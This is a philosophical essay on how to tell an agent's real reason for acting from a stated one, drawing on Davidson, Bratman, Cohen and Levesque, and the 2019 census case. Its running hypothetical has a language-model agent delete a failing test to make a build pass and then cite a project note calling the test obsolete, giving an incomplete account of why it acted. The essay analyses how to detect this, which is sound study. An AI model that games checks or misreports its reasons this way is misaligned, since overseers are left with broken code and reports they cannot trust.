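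### Matching the cause to its effect

McDonnell argues in *The Deviance in Deviant Causal Chains* that the fault lies in how we describe the cause. The argument uses Stephen Yablo's idea that a cause should be proportional to its effect, so its description should include everything the effect required and nothing more. In Yablo's example, a pigeon named Sophie has learned to peck at anything red. If she pecks at a scarlet triangle, the proportional cause is that it was red. "Scarlet" is too specific, since she would also have pecked at a crimson triangle, and "coloured" is too general, since she would not have pecked at a blue one.

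McDonnell then asks what unnerved the climber. It was surely the thought of deliberately harming someone, not any detail about ropes or grips. The proportional cause is therefore a general thought about harm, which does not match the specific act of loosening a hold on a rope. The climber's desire and belief seemed to cause the very movement they supported only because we described the cause in too much detail.

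McDonnell sees a problem with requiring all causes to be proportional. We say that drinking hemlock killed Socrates, even though many other poisons would also have killed him. McDonnell answers that a theory of action can require proportional causes without requiring them for causal claims in general.

The case is harder if the climber can calmly contemplate most kinds of harm but, having once lost a friend when a rope slipped, panics only at the thought of letting a rope slip. That specific thought is now the proportional cause of his panic, and it matches what his hands do, but when he lets go he is still not acting for a reason. Sensitivity to content gives a better result if we vary more than one detail. His movement does depend on what he thinks about, since he would not have panicked at the thought of cutting the rope, but it does not depend on which hand he means to use or when he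 means to let go.

### Whether there can be a general solution

Davidson doubted that anyone could state in general how a reason must cause an action. "What I despair of spelling out", he wrote, is the way in which attitudes must do so. His doubt follows from his view that no strict laws connect mind and body. *Mental Anomalism* sets out the connection with a formula:

(M1 & M2 & M3 & P1) → P2

Here M1 and M2 are the agent's desire and belief, M3 and P1 are the mental and physical conditions that supposedly make the causation non-deviant, and P2 is the resulting behaviour. If someone found conditions that excluded every deviant case, we could fill in a particular desire and belief and obtain the kind of exceptionless law that Davidson ruled out.

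This argument has less force if we want only a usable test. Davidson accepted that there are rough generalizations about minds, which hold other things being equal. A judge weighing evidence does not need a strict law and could use a condition that separates deviant from normal cases most of the time.

Keil defends Davidson's pessimism and adds another argument for it. Alvin Goldman had suggested letting neuroscience describe the normal causal process. Keil replies that causal routes are not right or wrong in themselves, just as a medicine's effects and side effects differ only in which ones people want. Scientists could look for a physical mark of deviance only after someone had sorted the cases by what the agents intended.

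We also can't simply compare events with the agent's plan, because plans leave most details open. The gunman's plan included nothing about wild pigs, so their stampede doesn't contradict it. Keil concludes that a deviant chain departs from the intention as the agent would specify it afterwards, knowing what happened. Following Christoph Lumer, he tests for this by considering whether the agent would have gone ahead in the same way if they had known about the complication beforehand. A footballer whose shot brushes the goalkeeper's hand on its way in would still have taken that shot, so he scored intentionally.

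Keil sets aside agents who are insincere or deceive themselves, but a judge can't. A gunman on trial has a strong incentive to say that he did not mean it to happen like that. Keil holds that the answer depends on how the agent was disposed before acting, so the judge can look for earlier evidence of what the agent would have accepted.

Torbjörn Tännsjö thinks we don't need a general criterion, because each type of action has its own standard for the right kind of causal chain. The climber must control the movements of his hands. But when someone kicks a ball, many of the leg's movements don't respond to any wish to move it in that way. Curving a shot as the footballer David Beckham did has a different standard from just kicking a ball.

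In his published reply, Schlosser says nobody ever required every movement of the leg to respond to an intention. The kick as a whole must respond, while the motor system controls its parts. A player who intends to bend the ball will adjust her kick accordingly, even if she often fails to bend it. Schlosser adds that Tännsjö never says what the separate standards are. The reply succeeds against the football examples, but Tännsjö is right that a judge has to know the type of action, because the type determines which details the agent could have controlled. A beginner who can't curve a ball will kick it in much the same way whichever direction he means it to bend, yet he still kicks it for a reason.

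*Reasons and Action Explanation* argues that the difficulty of saying how reasons guide an agent threatens every theory of action, so giving up causalism would not remove the problem.

### Varying the details of the reason

The practical check is to change the details of the reason while keeping the reason itself in place, and see whether the details of the action change to match. Testing what happens when the reason is removed can miss cases where the reason led to the action in the wrong way. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) proposes a precise removal test for artificial agents. Under this test, an agent intends an outcome if some other action would become just as good for the agent once it was guaranteed to bring about the same outcome. For example, Alice waters her plants intending them to grow, because she would no longer want to water them if they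 were certain to grow anyway.

Suppose the climber had known that a rescuer was about to take his partner's weight. He would not have had the frightening thought, and his grip would have held. An observer applying the test only to his behaviour would conclude that he let go to get rid of the weight. Ward and colleagues guard against this mistake by assuming that the agent changes its behaviour only to get more of what it wants. The climber does not fit this assumption, because his grip changed out of fear.

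The hoovering case can go wrong in the same way if the thought of having no time later agitates the person, and they start to hoover because they always do when upset. Lack of time supports hoovering early and also causes it, but in the wrong way, through agitation. We can test for this by asking what they would do if the chore they had no time for later were the washing-up. Someone acting for the stated reason would wash up, while the agitated person would still hoover.

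Suppose the language-model agent read a note in the project's files before it deleted the failing test. The note listed fax export as a feature the software no longer supports, and the failing test covered fax export. Suppose also that when the programmer removes the note, the agent leaves the test alone. The note made a difference, but it could have done so in two ways. The agent may have used it to work out which test was obsolete, or any mention of unsupported features may have been enough to make the agent delete whatever test was failing.

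The programmer can distinguish these by changing the note to name printing instead of fax export and checking whether the agent deletes a different test. If the printing test passes, the agent may leave it alone simply because deleting it would not help the build. A fairer comparison starts with both tests failing and changes only the feature named in the note. If the stated reason guides the agent, it should delete the fax test when the note names fax export and the printing test when the note names printing. If it deletes the fax test both times, or both tests both times, the content of the note is not guiding its choice.

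Smaller changes to the note test the connection more closely. If the note says that support for faxes will end next year, the agent should keep the test for now. If it says that only colour faxes have lost support, the agent should remove only the part of the test that covers them. Rewording the note without changing its meaning should make no difference. The programmer needs many runs of each version, as when removing a reason.

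The programmer should also check what selected the test for deletion. If a separate clean-up script reads the note and deletes the matching tests, the deletions will follow the note exactly even though the language model chose none of them, much as the neurophysiologist's patient moves as intended without acting. If the model does choose the test, it may be using the note to find a deletion it can defend, while still aiming to make the build pass.

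## Checking the reason against the order of the agent's plan

A language-model agent may be using a project note only to find a deletion it can defend, even if it follows the note exactly. To tell whether it is, a judge has to work out which steps the agent took in order to do which others.

The philosopher Michael Bratman's planning theory holds that intentions are parts of partial plans, which settle what to do and guide later reasoning. If he is right, a reason that belongs to the plan should show in the order of the agent's steps, while one the agent came up with afterwards usually won't.

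### Why an intention is more than a desire and a belief

Davidson's 1963 account explains an action done with an intention by the desire and belief that caused it. Bratman, in *Planning and the Stability of Intention* (1992), calls this a "glue theory", since it treats the intention as only the relations connecting the action with the desire and the belief. The theory does not easily cover someone who intends to fly home on Sunday but has done nothing about it yet, because there is no action to connect. Bratman therefore begins with intentions for the future and asks what people use them for.

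Rationality requires more consistency among intentions than among desires. *Two Faces of Intention* (Bratman, 1984) gives the example of someone who wants to play basketball today and also wants to finish a paper today, but knows there is time for only one. It is not irrational to have both desires, but it would be irrational to intend to do both.

People can also choose between two options that they find equally attractive. Bratman used such ties to argue against Davidson's later proposal that an intention is an all-out judgement that an action is desirable. If the judgement is that the action is better than every alternative, nobody could choose between two options they find equally good. If it is only that the action is no worse than the alternatives, a person could judge this of both options, and so intend both while knowing that they can't do both. Choosing one must therefore involve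 a commitment beyond the judgement of merit. Someone who breaks a tie between two restaurants may have an excellent reason for going to the one they picked but no reason for picking it over the other.

Bratman thinks people commit themselves in advance because they often lack time to deliberate when the moment comes, and because they have to coordinate with other people and with their own later actions.

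### How a plan shapes later reasoning

In Bratman's main example, he is staying at a hotel and intends to fly home to San Francisco on Sunday evening. The plan is partial, because he has not decided when to leave the hotel or how to get to the airport. It is also hierarchical, because he will leave the hotel to reach the airport, and go to the airport to fly home. His spouse is going to meet him when he lands and has made plans that depend on his.

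Because he intends to fly, he has to work out how to reach the airport. He could take the afternoon limo, but he also plans to meet an old friend that afternoon, so he rules the limo out without weighing its price or comfort. He could still take a cab or a bus after seeing his friend, and he weighs speed and convenience against cost only when choosing between these two. If he decides to take a cab at six, he will normally at least try to take one then.

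The demand for consistency rules out the limo, because an agent should be able to carry out all his plans together if his beliefs are true. The demand for means-end coherence is why he has to think about transport at all. Under it, an agent who intends an end must also settle, in time, on the means he believes it needs. This does not oblige him to take a cab, because he could also give up the flight. But he cannot coherently go on intending to fly, and believing that he must leave by six to do it, without settling on a way to get there.

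Plans also need to be stable. If Bratman reconsidered Sunday's flight every hour, neither he nor his spouse could arrange anything around it, so his default is not to reconsider it unless something relevant changes.

Bratman says that intentions provide "framework reasons", which determine what options are worth considering. The intention to fly is not another reason to fly, because if it were, people could create a reason for a foolish action just by deciding on it. A judge who hears "I'd already decided to" learns why the agent took a step towards a goal, but not why the agent had that goal.

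Philosophers disagree about whether anyone ought to obey these demands as such. Joseph Raz and Niko Kolodny argue that there are only reasons for particular actions, and no further requirement to be coherent. Bratman at first defended the demands as useful in the long run. In *Rational Planning Agency*, Bratman (2017) grants that this usefulness does not fully explain their force in a particular case, and adds that they track what it takes for a planning agent to govern itself. A judge need not settle this dispute, because using plans as evidence requires only that agents mostly plan coherently. The evidence is weaker for people who plan badly, since someone who turns up at a lake without a swimsuit may still have gone there to swim.

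### Doing something intentionally without intending it

Bratman uses a series of video game examples to argue against what he calls the Simple View, which holds that people intend to do whatever they do intentionally.

A skilled player tries to guide a missile into a target in a difficult video game. He doubts that he will succeed, but he hits the target in just the way he was trying to, so he has hit it intentionally. Next, he plays two such games at once, one with each hand. He hits target 1 intentionally, as before, and misses target 2. In the last version, he knows that the two machines are linked and will both shut down if he is about to hit both targets at once. He can win a reward for hitting either target, but he cannot hit both. Since each shot is difficult, he sensibly tries for both, and again he hits target 1.

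According to the Simple View, he must have intended to hit target 1. He was trying just as hard to hit target 2, so he must have intended that too. He would then have had two intentions that he knew he could not carry out together, which would make him irrational. But his strategy was reasonable, so Bratman concludes that he did not intend to hit either target. He may have intended to try for each target, or to hit one of the two, and he hit target 1 intentionally while carrying out that intention.

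A defender of the Simple View could reply that all the player did intentionally was hit one of the two targets. Bratman answers that the player adjusted his aim at target 1 by watching that target, and stopped because he saw that he had hit it. If the machine had signaled only that he had hit one of the targets, the reply would be more plausible.

In *Belief, Intention, Intentional Action, and the Simple View*, Speaks (2004) points out a weakness in the demand for consistency. An author can believe every statement in a book and also believe that the book contains a mistake. These beliefs conflict, yet the author seems reasonable, so perhaps it can also be reasonable to hold conflicting intentions. Hugh McCann also objected that Bratman's solution posits extra states that resemble intentions but aren't.

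Speaks thinks Bratman has a more convincing argument later in the same paper, one that does not depend on the games. A runner intends to run a marathon and knows that this will wear down his sneakers. If he has to be at the track by nine, he will work out how to get there, but he will not work out how to wear down his sneakers. But if the sneakers are a family heirloom and he notices during the race that he is wearing them down, he does so intentionally. He can't excuse himself to his family by saying that he didn't mean to run in them, though he could truthfully say that he wasn't running in order to ruin them.

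Agents do not have to intend every part of what they do. A skilled basketball player may know that she has to stop on her left foot to take a jump shot, but her plan can simply be to take the shot. A judge should not expect a separate reason for each movement in a practised routine.

### Intended means and expected side effects

In his 1987 book, *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason*, Bratman applied the theory to two pilots. Di Nucci's *Strategic Bombing, Causal Beliefs, and Double Effect* traces the example to Allied bombing policy in the Second World War and to later philosophical debate about it. Terror Bomber plans to bomb a school because killing the children will terrorize the enemy's population and so weaken the enemy. Strategic Bomber plans to bomb a munitions plant. He knows the school is next to the plant and the children will die. He has worried a lot about this and decided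 that destroying the plant is worth it.

Both pilots expect the deaths, and Bratman does not deny that both kill intentionally. But the deaths are a means in Terror Bomber's plan and only an expected side effect in Strategic Bomber's. Peet (2022), in *Contrastive Intentions*, lists three features that Bratman associates with intending something. We can use them to separate the pilots:

- **It poses a problem of means.** Terror Bomber has to find out when the children are in school. Strategic Bomber has to find out how thick the factory roof is.
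- **It rules out other options.** Suppose that a decoy flight would draw off the enemy's fighters but cause the teachers to evacuate the school. Terror Bomber has to reject the decoy, while Strategic Bomber can use it.
- **It leads the agent to try.** If the children move to another building the day before, Terror Bomber has to change his target. Strategic Bomber can leave his plan as it is.

Di Nucci asks where this difference could come from if the pilots have the same beliefs. Suppose both want to weaken the enemy, and both believe that killing the children would do so and that destroying the plant would too. They also know that neither can happen without the other. Their desires and beliefs then match completely, and Di Nucci thinks that choosing between the plans is like choosing between two equally good options. If Terror Bomber is worse, it is because he chose to aim at the children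 when he believed that aiming at the plant would work just as well. Suppose instead that only Terror Bomber believes that killing the children would weaken the enemy. Then, for all we know, Strategic Bomber would also have aimed at the children if he had shared that belief.

These are serious objections to using the case in ethics, which is Di Nucci's target, but weaker objections to using it as a test of reasons. If two agents can share all their relevant desires and beliefs and still differ in what they are trying to bring about, that supports Bratman's claim that intentions are something beyond desires and beliefs. What Strategic Bomber would have done with other beliefs does not change what he was doing with the beliefs he had. Di Nucci does identify a practical difficulty, though. If the pilots never have to choose between the plant and the children, the two raids may look identical,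 and a judge will have to rely on how each pilot prepared.

Peet doubts that people can separate side effects from their intentions so neatly. In his example, a billionaire pays Ben to fill a house with poisonous gas. Ben discovers a family inside and reluctantly keeps pumping. He seriously considered the deaths before going ahead, so he decided on them along with the rest of the outcome, and people normally intend what they decide on. Yet it sounds wrong to say that he intended to kill the family. Peet's solution is that intentions involve a contrast. Ben intends to kill the family rather than stop pumping, but he does not intend to kill them rather than let them live, since he would happily fill the house without harming anyone. Someone who says "I never intended that" can therefore be telling the truth about their aim while leaving out what they were prepared to do for money.

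The pilots' example helps a judge mainly with claims about good effects. Nearly every action has several foreseeable benefits, so an agent who needs a respectable reason can pick one afterwards. The agent may really have expected that benefit, but expecting a result is different from acting for the sake of it. Strategic Bomber, for example, expects the deaths but does not drop the bombs to cause them. If the benefit was the aim, the agent should at some point have taken steps to secure it.

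### The sequence check

Bratman's account lets a judge turn a stated reason into predictions about what the agent did. If the reason gives the end for which the agent acted, four things should follow:

1. **Preparation.** Because ends call for means, the agent should have taken, or at least settled on, the steps it believed the end required.
2. **Order.** Steps that depend on a piece of information should come after the agent has got it, and the reason should already be at work when the agent chooses among the options.
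3. **Excluded options.** The agent should have dropped options that would defeat the end, even attractive ones, and should not have dismissed without explanation an easier way of achieving it.
4. **Stopping point.** The agent should stop when it believes it has achieved the end, or has given up on it, and not when it has achieved something else.

The judge should write down the predictions of the stated reason and of its main rival before looking at the record, because afterwards it is too easy to find a plan that fits whatever happened. Predictions that both reasons share don't help the judge choose between them. For example, a pilot would fuel the aircraft under either reason.

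A missing step is weak evidence against a stated reason if the step was easy to skip or do mentally. It is stronger evidence if the agent believed the step was essential and had plenty of time for it. Order can also mislead when people change their minds. Someone may go to a town to see a museum, learn on the train that a friend lives there, and stay the night to see the friend. Seeing the friend can fully explain why they stayed, but not why they set out. The judge therefore has to ask which decision the stated reason is supposed to explain.

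### The census case

The US Supreme Court applied something close to this check in Department of Commerce v. New York in June 2019. In March 2018 Wilbur Ross, the Secretary of Commerce, had announced that the 2020 census would ask people whether they were citizens. He said the Department of Justice had requested the question because it needed better data to enforce the Voting Rights Act, a law against racial discrimination in voting.

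The Justice Department had sent such a request in December 2017. But internal documents and testimony showed that Ross had wanted the question since soon after taking office early that year. His staff first tried to get a request from the Department of Homeland Security and from the office that runs the immigration courts, neither of which enforces the Voting Rights Act. When that failed, they looked into whether Ross could add the question without a request. Ross himself later approached the Attorney General, and Commerce officials contributed to the Justice Department's eventual letter. After sending it, the Justice Department declined to meet the Census Bureau to discuss other ways of getting the data.

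Chief Justice John Roberts wrote for a five-justice majority that the voting-rights explanation, the only one Ross had given, "seems to have been contrived". The Court sent the matter back to the department, and the government soon dropped the question.

The case fits poorly with all four predictions that follow from the stated reason. People who want data to enforce a law would be expected to start with those who enforce it, but the staff tried two other agencies first. The decision to seek the question came months before the reason for it. Officials who needed the data would have had reason to hear about other ways to get it, but they turned down the meeting. The search for an agency to request the question ended when one agreed.

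Roberts accepted that officials may arrive with policies in mind and look for support for them, and that a court may not reject a stated reason merely because there were also unstated ones. He also held, with the four more conservative justices, that the evidence before Ross could reasonably support the choice to ask the question. So better data for enforcing voting rights could be a good normative reason for the question without being Ross's reason for adding it.

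Justice Clarence Thomas, writing for three of the four dissenters, thought the evidence showed at most that leaders in both departments wanted the question for a variety of reasons. He had a fair point about the limits of what the order of events can establish. The documents are strong evidence that voting rights was not the reason the process began, but they do not prove that Ross gave voting rights no weight by March 2018. The Court did not say what his real reason was.

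### The hoovering and the deleted test

In the hoovering case, the neighbour's annoyance could be an aim or an expected side effect. Suppose the hoover has a quiet setting that cleans just as well. Someone who hoovers early only because there is no time later can use it, but someone who hoovers to annoy the neighbour has to leave it off. It also helps to look at when the person stops. If the floor is clean and they go over it again until the neighbour bangs on the wall, they were not hoovering just to get it clean.

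But the sequence check can miss a reason that only decides between two options. When Bratman chooses between the cab and the bus, speed may decide the matter even though he has no plan to travel fast for its own sake. A person with time for only one chore may pick the hoovering over the washing-up partly because it will annoy the neighbour, then hoover in the ordinary way and stop when the floor is clean. An observer could not detect that reason from how the person prepared or when they stopped.

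The programmer told the language-model agent to make the build pass, so any sensible account of its plan has to include that goal. The agent may also have ruled out deleting tests for features that the software still supports. It would then have deleted the test to make the build pass, and deletion would have been acceptable because the software no longer supported the feature. Its statement that the test was obsolete would be true but incomplete. The table compares this possibility with the two simpler explanations, "the test was obsolete" and "the build had to pass."

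| | Clearing out obsolete tests | Making the build pass by any means | Making the build pass without deleting useful tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the agent looks for first | Features the software has dropped | Whatever is blocking the build | Whatever is blocking the build |
| When it checks whether the feature has support | Before choosing a test | After the deletion, or never | After finding the failing test, before deleting it |
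| What it rules out | Keeping an obsolete test because it passes | Nothing that would make the build pass | Deleting a test for a supported feature |
| When it stops | When no obsolete tests remain | When the build passes | When the build passes |

The log of an agent's actions can often help show whether it deleted a test because the test was obsolete. If the agent first checked whether the feature was still supported after deleting the test, that counts against any explanation in which obsolescence played a part. If it checked before the deletion, the judge still has to look at how it searched. Suppose the current manual lists fax export as supported, and the agent reads this, keeps searching, finds an old planning document that proposes dropping the feature, and stops there. The agent consulted the record before acting, but it stopped once it had something to cite, without establishing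 whether the feature was supported. An agent that had already settled on the deletion and wanted a justification would search this way.

The programmer should also look at what the agent tried before it deleted anything. If it first tried to repair the fax code, then tried to make the build skip the test, and only then looked up the feature, it was probably working towards a passing build throughout. This is an inference from the agent's visible steps. Separate tests are needed to find out whether anything inside a language model works as a plan.

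### Whether an intention is a kind of belief

Some philosophers, known as cognitivists, think that intentions are beliefs or at least involve them. They point out that "I intend to go, but I might not" sounds odd, and that people usually express an intention by saying what they are going to do. Marušić and Schwenkler, in *Intending is Believing*, take the strongest position, that an intention is a belief about what one will do, reached through practical reasoning. In their example from Anscombe, someone says "I am going to fail this exam." This is a prediction if the speaker says it because they have not studied, but it expresses an intention if they say it because failing will impress someone they are in love with.

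Cognitivism explains means-end coherence as a requirement on beliefs. If I believe that I will fly home, and that I can fly home only if I leave by six, then I ought to believe that I will leave by six. If I don't settle on the means, I have failed to draw an obvious conclusion. Bratman replies that this does not explain why I have to *intend* to leave, since I could fill the gap in my beliefs by predicting that somebody will drag me to the airport. He also argues that he can intend to do something without believing that he will do it. He may intend to stop at a bookstore on his way home while knowing that he tends to go into "automatic pilot" on his bike and may well ride past.

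Cognitivism might undermine the sequence check by removing the difference between the pilots. Both believe that they will kill the children, and if believing were enough for intending, every expected side effect would be intended. Marušić and Schwenkler avoid this result by counting a belief as an intention only if the agent holds it in view of what makes the action worthwhile. Strategic Bomber's belief that the children will die is based on having seen where the school is, whereas Terror Bomber's is based on his decision to kill them to weaken the enemy.

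So a judge who accepts cognitivism can keep the check but describe it as a way to find out what the agent's belief about the future is based on. Cognitivism does make a record of an agent correctly forecasting a result before acting less useful as evidence, because the record does not show whether the forecast was a plan or a prediction. To tell which it was, the judge has to look for the steps the agent took towards that result.

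### Whether people choose ends and means together

A more direct challenge comes from reinforcement learning, the study in computing and cognitive science of how agents learn from the outcomes of their choices. When an outcome is better or worse than the agent expected, the agent revises its estimate of the action's value. In "model-based" versions, the agent also learns how likely each action is to lead from one situation to another. It can then simulate different series of actions and compare their expected results before acting.

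*Plans, Planning, and Intention*, a 2026 conference abstract, argues that planning consists in this kind of simulation. Its main evidence comes from tasks in which people's first choice affects which options they are likely to face next. That choice responds to both the value of the later outcomes and the chance of reaching them, as expected if people simulate the whole sequence.

Two conclusions in the abstract contradict Bratman. He holds that forming an intention ends deliberation and comes before planning, but if planning is simulation, then planning is a form of deliberation. He also holds that an intention turns the agent's attention from ends to means. But in a simulation, the agent works out what an end is worth by running through the actions that might lead to it, so it selects the end and the means together. The agent can do this at several levels of detail, from getting a drink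 to the angle at which the arm reaches for the glass.

If this is right, a judge cannot require an agent to have chosen its end before its means. A hungry person may open the fridge, see eggs, and decide at the same moment to have an omelette and to use the eggs. Hunger and the omelette can still be true reasons for cracking the eggs, even though the person looked in the fridge before wanting an omelette.

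*Looking deeper into the algorithms underlying human planning* (Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues, 2026) reports that tree search, in which an agent simulates branching sequences of possible actions and outcomes, has become the main framework for modelling human planning. But showing that people simulate their options is not enough to reject Bratman's theory. Bratman's traveller still has to compare the cab with the bus after deciding to fly, because his intention settles only whether to fly. Bratman's case for plans also rests on limited time and the need to coordinate, which a short laboratory task hardly tests. Someone could simulate two stages of choice completely, but nobody simulates every route to the airport before booking a flight, and the traveller's spouse needs to know the flight number before he has chosen his cab. People may well arrive at an intention through simulation, and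 the intention then limits what they have to simulate next.

The sequence check requires only that the reason be influencing the agent's choice by the time the agent settles on the action. This is also weaker than the claim the abstract denies, since the agent does not have to choose the end first and the means later. A simulation meets the requirement only if it includes the outcome the agent later cites.

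The objection limits where the check is useful. When an agent takes in a situation and acts within a second or two, there may be no stage at which it has the end but not the means, so the order of its steps will reveal little. The census decision, by contrast, took more than a year, passed through several departments and left a trail of emails. In a case like that, the end and the means can be chosen months apart, and a judge can see which came first.

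## Checking what the agent does when its plan may fail

If two aims call for the same steps in the same order, an observer can't tell them apart while everything works, but often can when something breaks. Suppose the hoover dies. Someone who wants a clean floor and has no time later will check the fuse and then fetch a broom. Someone who wants to annoy the neighbour with the noise has no use for a broom, and may move the furniture instead.

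An agent pursuing a goal watches for signs that it is failing to reach it. If an attempt fails, the agent tries again or switches to another means, and it stops once it believes it has reached the goal or never will. A judge can therefore learn more about the agent's goal from one setback than from many successes, provided the agent noticed the setback and could do something about it.

### Commitment as a persistent goal

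Cohen and Levesque (1990), in *Persistence, Intention, and Commitment*, put this pattern into logic. They were computer scientists who wanted principles that could serve as specifications for artificial agents and also roughly describe human action. Their idea was to define an agent's commitment to a goal by the conditions under which the agent can drop it. Creel, Menzel and Ioerger (2007), in *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation*, restate the definition of such a "persistent goal". With the original word GOAL where they write CHOOSE, it reads:

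(P-GOAL x p) ≡ (GOAL x (LATER p)) ∧ (BEL x ¬p) ∧ [BEFORE ((BEL x p) ∨ (BEL x □¬p)) ¬(GOAL x (LATER p))]

Here x is the agent and p is the outcome. BEL stands for "believes", ¬ for "not", ∧ for "and", ∨ for "or" and □ for "always, from now on". LATER p means that p is false now but will be true at some point. BEFORE a b means that if b ever comes true, a comes true first. In words, x has chosen for p to come true later, believes p isn't true yet, and will not give up this choice before believing either that p is true or that it never will be.

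The first clause uses "goal" in a wider sense than usual. An agent's goals include everything that is true in all the futures it has chosen, and it can choose only futures it believes possible. So its goals include whatever it thinks will unavoidably come with its plan. Strategic Bomber, who bombs a munitions plant knowing children next door will die, has their deaths as a "goal" in this sense.

The second clause ensures that there is something left to achieve. If someone says they hoovered to get the floor clean, but they already believed it was spotless, getting it clean was not their goal.

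The third clause does the most to separate ends from side effects. It allows the agent to drop a goal only on achieving it or concluding that it is impossible. If the school is evacuated the day before the raid, Strategic Bomber stops expecting the children to die, but he doesn't think they are already dead or that nobody could ever kill them. He has dropped the "goal" in a way the clause forbids, so it was never a persistent goal. But Creel and colleagues note that a small part of the side-effect problem remains. If nothing ever makes Strategic Bomber doubt that the children will die, his actual history contains no violation of the third clause. A judge then has to ask what he would have done if the school had been empty.

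Both exits depend on what the agent believes. An agent that wrongly thinks it has succeeded will stop early without being insincere, so the judge has to find out what the agent knew about the result before drawing any conclusion from the fact that it stopped.

### Dropping a goal when its purpose lapses

An agent with only these two exits would sometimes behave absurdly. Suppose Bratman's traveller has a persistent goal of taking a cab to the airport, and then the airline cancels his flight. He has not yet taken the cab, and cabs are still running, so he would have to keep trying to get one. Cohen and Levesque called this kind of commitment fanatical. They therefore also allowed agents to adopt an intention relative to other beliefs and goals, and to drop it when these no longer hold. Levesque, Cohen and Nunes (1990), in *On Acting Together*, write the relativized version, slightly changed,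 with an extra condition q:

(PGOAL x p q) ≡ (BEL x ¬p) ∧ (GOAL x ◇p) ∧ (UNTIL [(BEL x p) ∨ (BEL x □¬p) ∨ (BEL x ¬q)] (GOAL x ◇p))

The symbol ◇ means "eventually", and UNTIL a b means that b stays true until a does. The agent keeps p as a goal until it believes that p is true, that p is impossible, or that q is false. Here q is a reason the agent may have for keeping the goal, and often it is a larger goal. For example, the traveller wants a cab for as long as he wants to catch the flight.

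Rao and Georgeff (1991), in *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, distinguish agents by how readily they drop an intention. A blindly committed agent keeps an intention until it believes it has succeeded. A single-minded agent also drops the intention when it no longer thinks success is possible, and an open-minded agent drops it when it no longer has the goal that the intention served.

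The third exit is the most useful for testing a stated reason, because q is often the very reason the agent has given. The person who hoovers early says that there will be no time later. If a message at five past seven cancels everything else that day, this reason no longer applies, and they can put the hoover away. They may well finish anyway, since the hoover is already out. It would be stronger evidence against the stated reason if they carried on after the cancellation but stopped on learning that the neighbour was away.

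A programmer can interrupt the language-model agent in the same way after it decides to delete the failing test but before it does so. The programmer might tell it either that the software will support the feature again or that failing tests no longer block the build. An agent that is deleting the test only because it is obsolete should stop after the first message and carry on after the second. An agent that is deleting it only to get the build to pass should do the reverse.

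### Problems with the formal theory

The definition does not require the agent to do anything, and Munindar Singh showed that this leads to odd results. Cohen and Levesque assumed that nobody keeps a goal for ever. Suppose someone has a persistent goal of winning the lottery, is never wrong when they believe they have won, and doesn't conclude that winning is impossible before dropping the goal. They must drop it eventually, and they can do so only once they believe they have won. Since that belief is never wrong, they do win, even if they never buy a ticket.

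Creel and colleagues repair the theory by adding the assumption that agents do not put things off forever. Unless an agent comes to believe that the outcome is impossible, it must eventually form a plan it believes is certain to work and act on it. A judge should add the same assumption. Someone who has wanted for ten years to write to an estranged brother, but has never bought a stamp, meets all the conditions on dropping a goal but has given little evidence that the goal motivates them.

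Singh also pointed out that, under the original definition, an agent can't intentionally do the same thing twice in a row, because it can't have the goal of having just done something that it believes it has just done. *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation* solves this by tying each action to an expected outcome. A lumberjack swings an axe the same way many times, but expects each swing to deepen the cut.

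This solution also explains more clearly why an agent tries again. If an agent sees that its action hasn't produced the expected outcome, but still thinks that outcome possible, it remains committed to the outcome and will look for another action to bring it about. For example, checking the fuse and fetching a broom are very different actions, but each could lead to a clean floor. The judge should therefore compare attempts by their expected outcomes, not by how similar they look.

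### Failure in a shared task

When people act together, giving up has a further requirement. Levesque and colleagues imagine two drivers, A and B, who set off in convoy because B doesn't know the way home. Each intends to do his part as long as the other does. If B recognises a street and realises he can now get home, he has achieved his own goal, and these separate intentions don't stop him from pulling over to enjoy the view. A will see him stop but won't know whether he has found his way or broken down. Even if neither driver has made such a discovery, each may suspect that the other has, and that suspicion alone can lead them to split up.

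Levesque and colleagues conclude that joint commitment needs more than two individual commitments. A team member who privately discovers that the goal is achieved or impossible can stop pursuing it, but acquires a new goal of making this discovery mutually believed, meaning that both members believe it, believe that the other does, and so on. The new goal lasts until they reach that mutual belief. Levesque and colleagues use this to explain why contracts usually require concrete deliverables, since a party must be ready to show that it has done what it agreed to do.

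If an agent says it acted to help someone with a shared task, the judge can check whether it reported its setbacks. If the language-model agent tried to repair the code, failed, and then deleted the test, a partner in the task would tell the programmer about the failed repair, because a programmer who wants working software needs to know that the code may still be broken. Leaving it out would count against the claim that the agent was trying to help the programmer get working software. It would not prove that the agent had some other aim, because the agent might have thought the detail unimportant.

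### Guaranteeing the outcome in advance

If an agent stops once it has reached its goal, it should also have no need to act when the goal is certain to be reached anyway. Ward and colleagues base their definition of intention on this idea. They ask whether another action would have been just as good if it were certain to bring about the same outcome.

In one example, Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance money, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. He would no longer want to start the fire if he were going to get the money anyway, but he would still want to if the car were going to be destroyed anyway. So he intended to get the money but not to destroy the car.

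In the build example, suppose that a passing build is worth 1 to the language-model agent. Deleting the test makes the build pass with probability 0.95 and subtracts 0.10 from the expected value, while repairing the code makes it pass with probability 0.60 and subtracts 0.05. Deletion then has an expected value of 0.95 − 0.10 = 0.85, and repair has 0.60 − 0.05 = 0.55, so the agent deletes the test. The table shows what happens under different guarantees.

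| What is certain | Value of deleting | Value of repairing |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.85 | 0.55 |
| The build passes if the agent repairs the code | 0.85 | 0.95 |
| The build passes whatever the agent does | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| The build does whatever it would have done after a deletion | 0.85 | 0.90 |

The second row uses the informal definition, which applies the guarantee only to the alternative action. The third is the experiment a programmer would find easiest to run. The fourth is closest to the formal definition, which fixes the outcome at the value the agent's actual choice would have produced, here a pass only 95 times in 100. In all three rows, repairing becomes the better choice, so the agent deleted the test intending to make the build pass.

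The formal definition further requires that the outcome be fixed only where this is needed to make the alternative as good. If repair is the only alternative, this means the cases where deletion would have worked and repair would have failed. Fixing the outcome in those cases gives repair a value between 0.90 and 0.95, depending on how often both methods would have failed. Where repair would also have worked, the agent does not count as having intended the pass, because the build would have passed either way. But if the agent could also have done nothing, and the build would then have failed, it counts as having intended the pass wherever deletion would have worked. The verdict in a particular case can therefore depend on which alternatives the judge allows.

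The example illustrates the definition but can't show what moves a real agent, because it assumes that the agent values a passing build. A programmer who doesn't know what the agent values has to watch its behaviour. They could set the build to pass even when this test fails. If the agent then leaves the test alone, that is evidence that its aim was a passing build. If it still deletes the test, it had another reason that was enough on its own. The test may have been obsolete, for example, but the programmer would have to check that separately.

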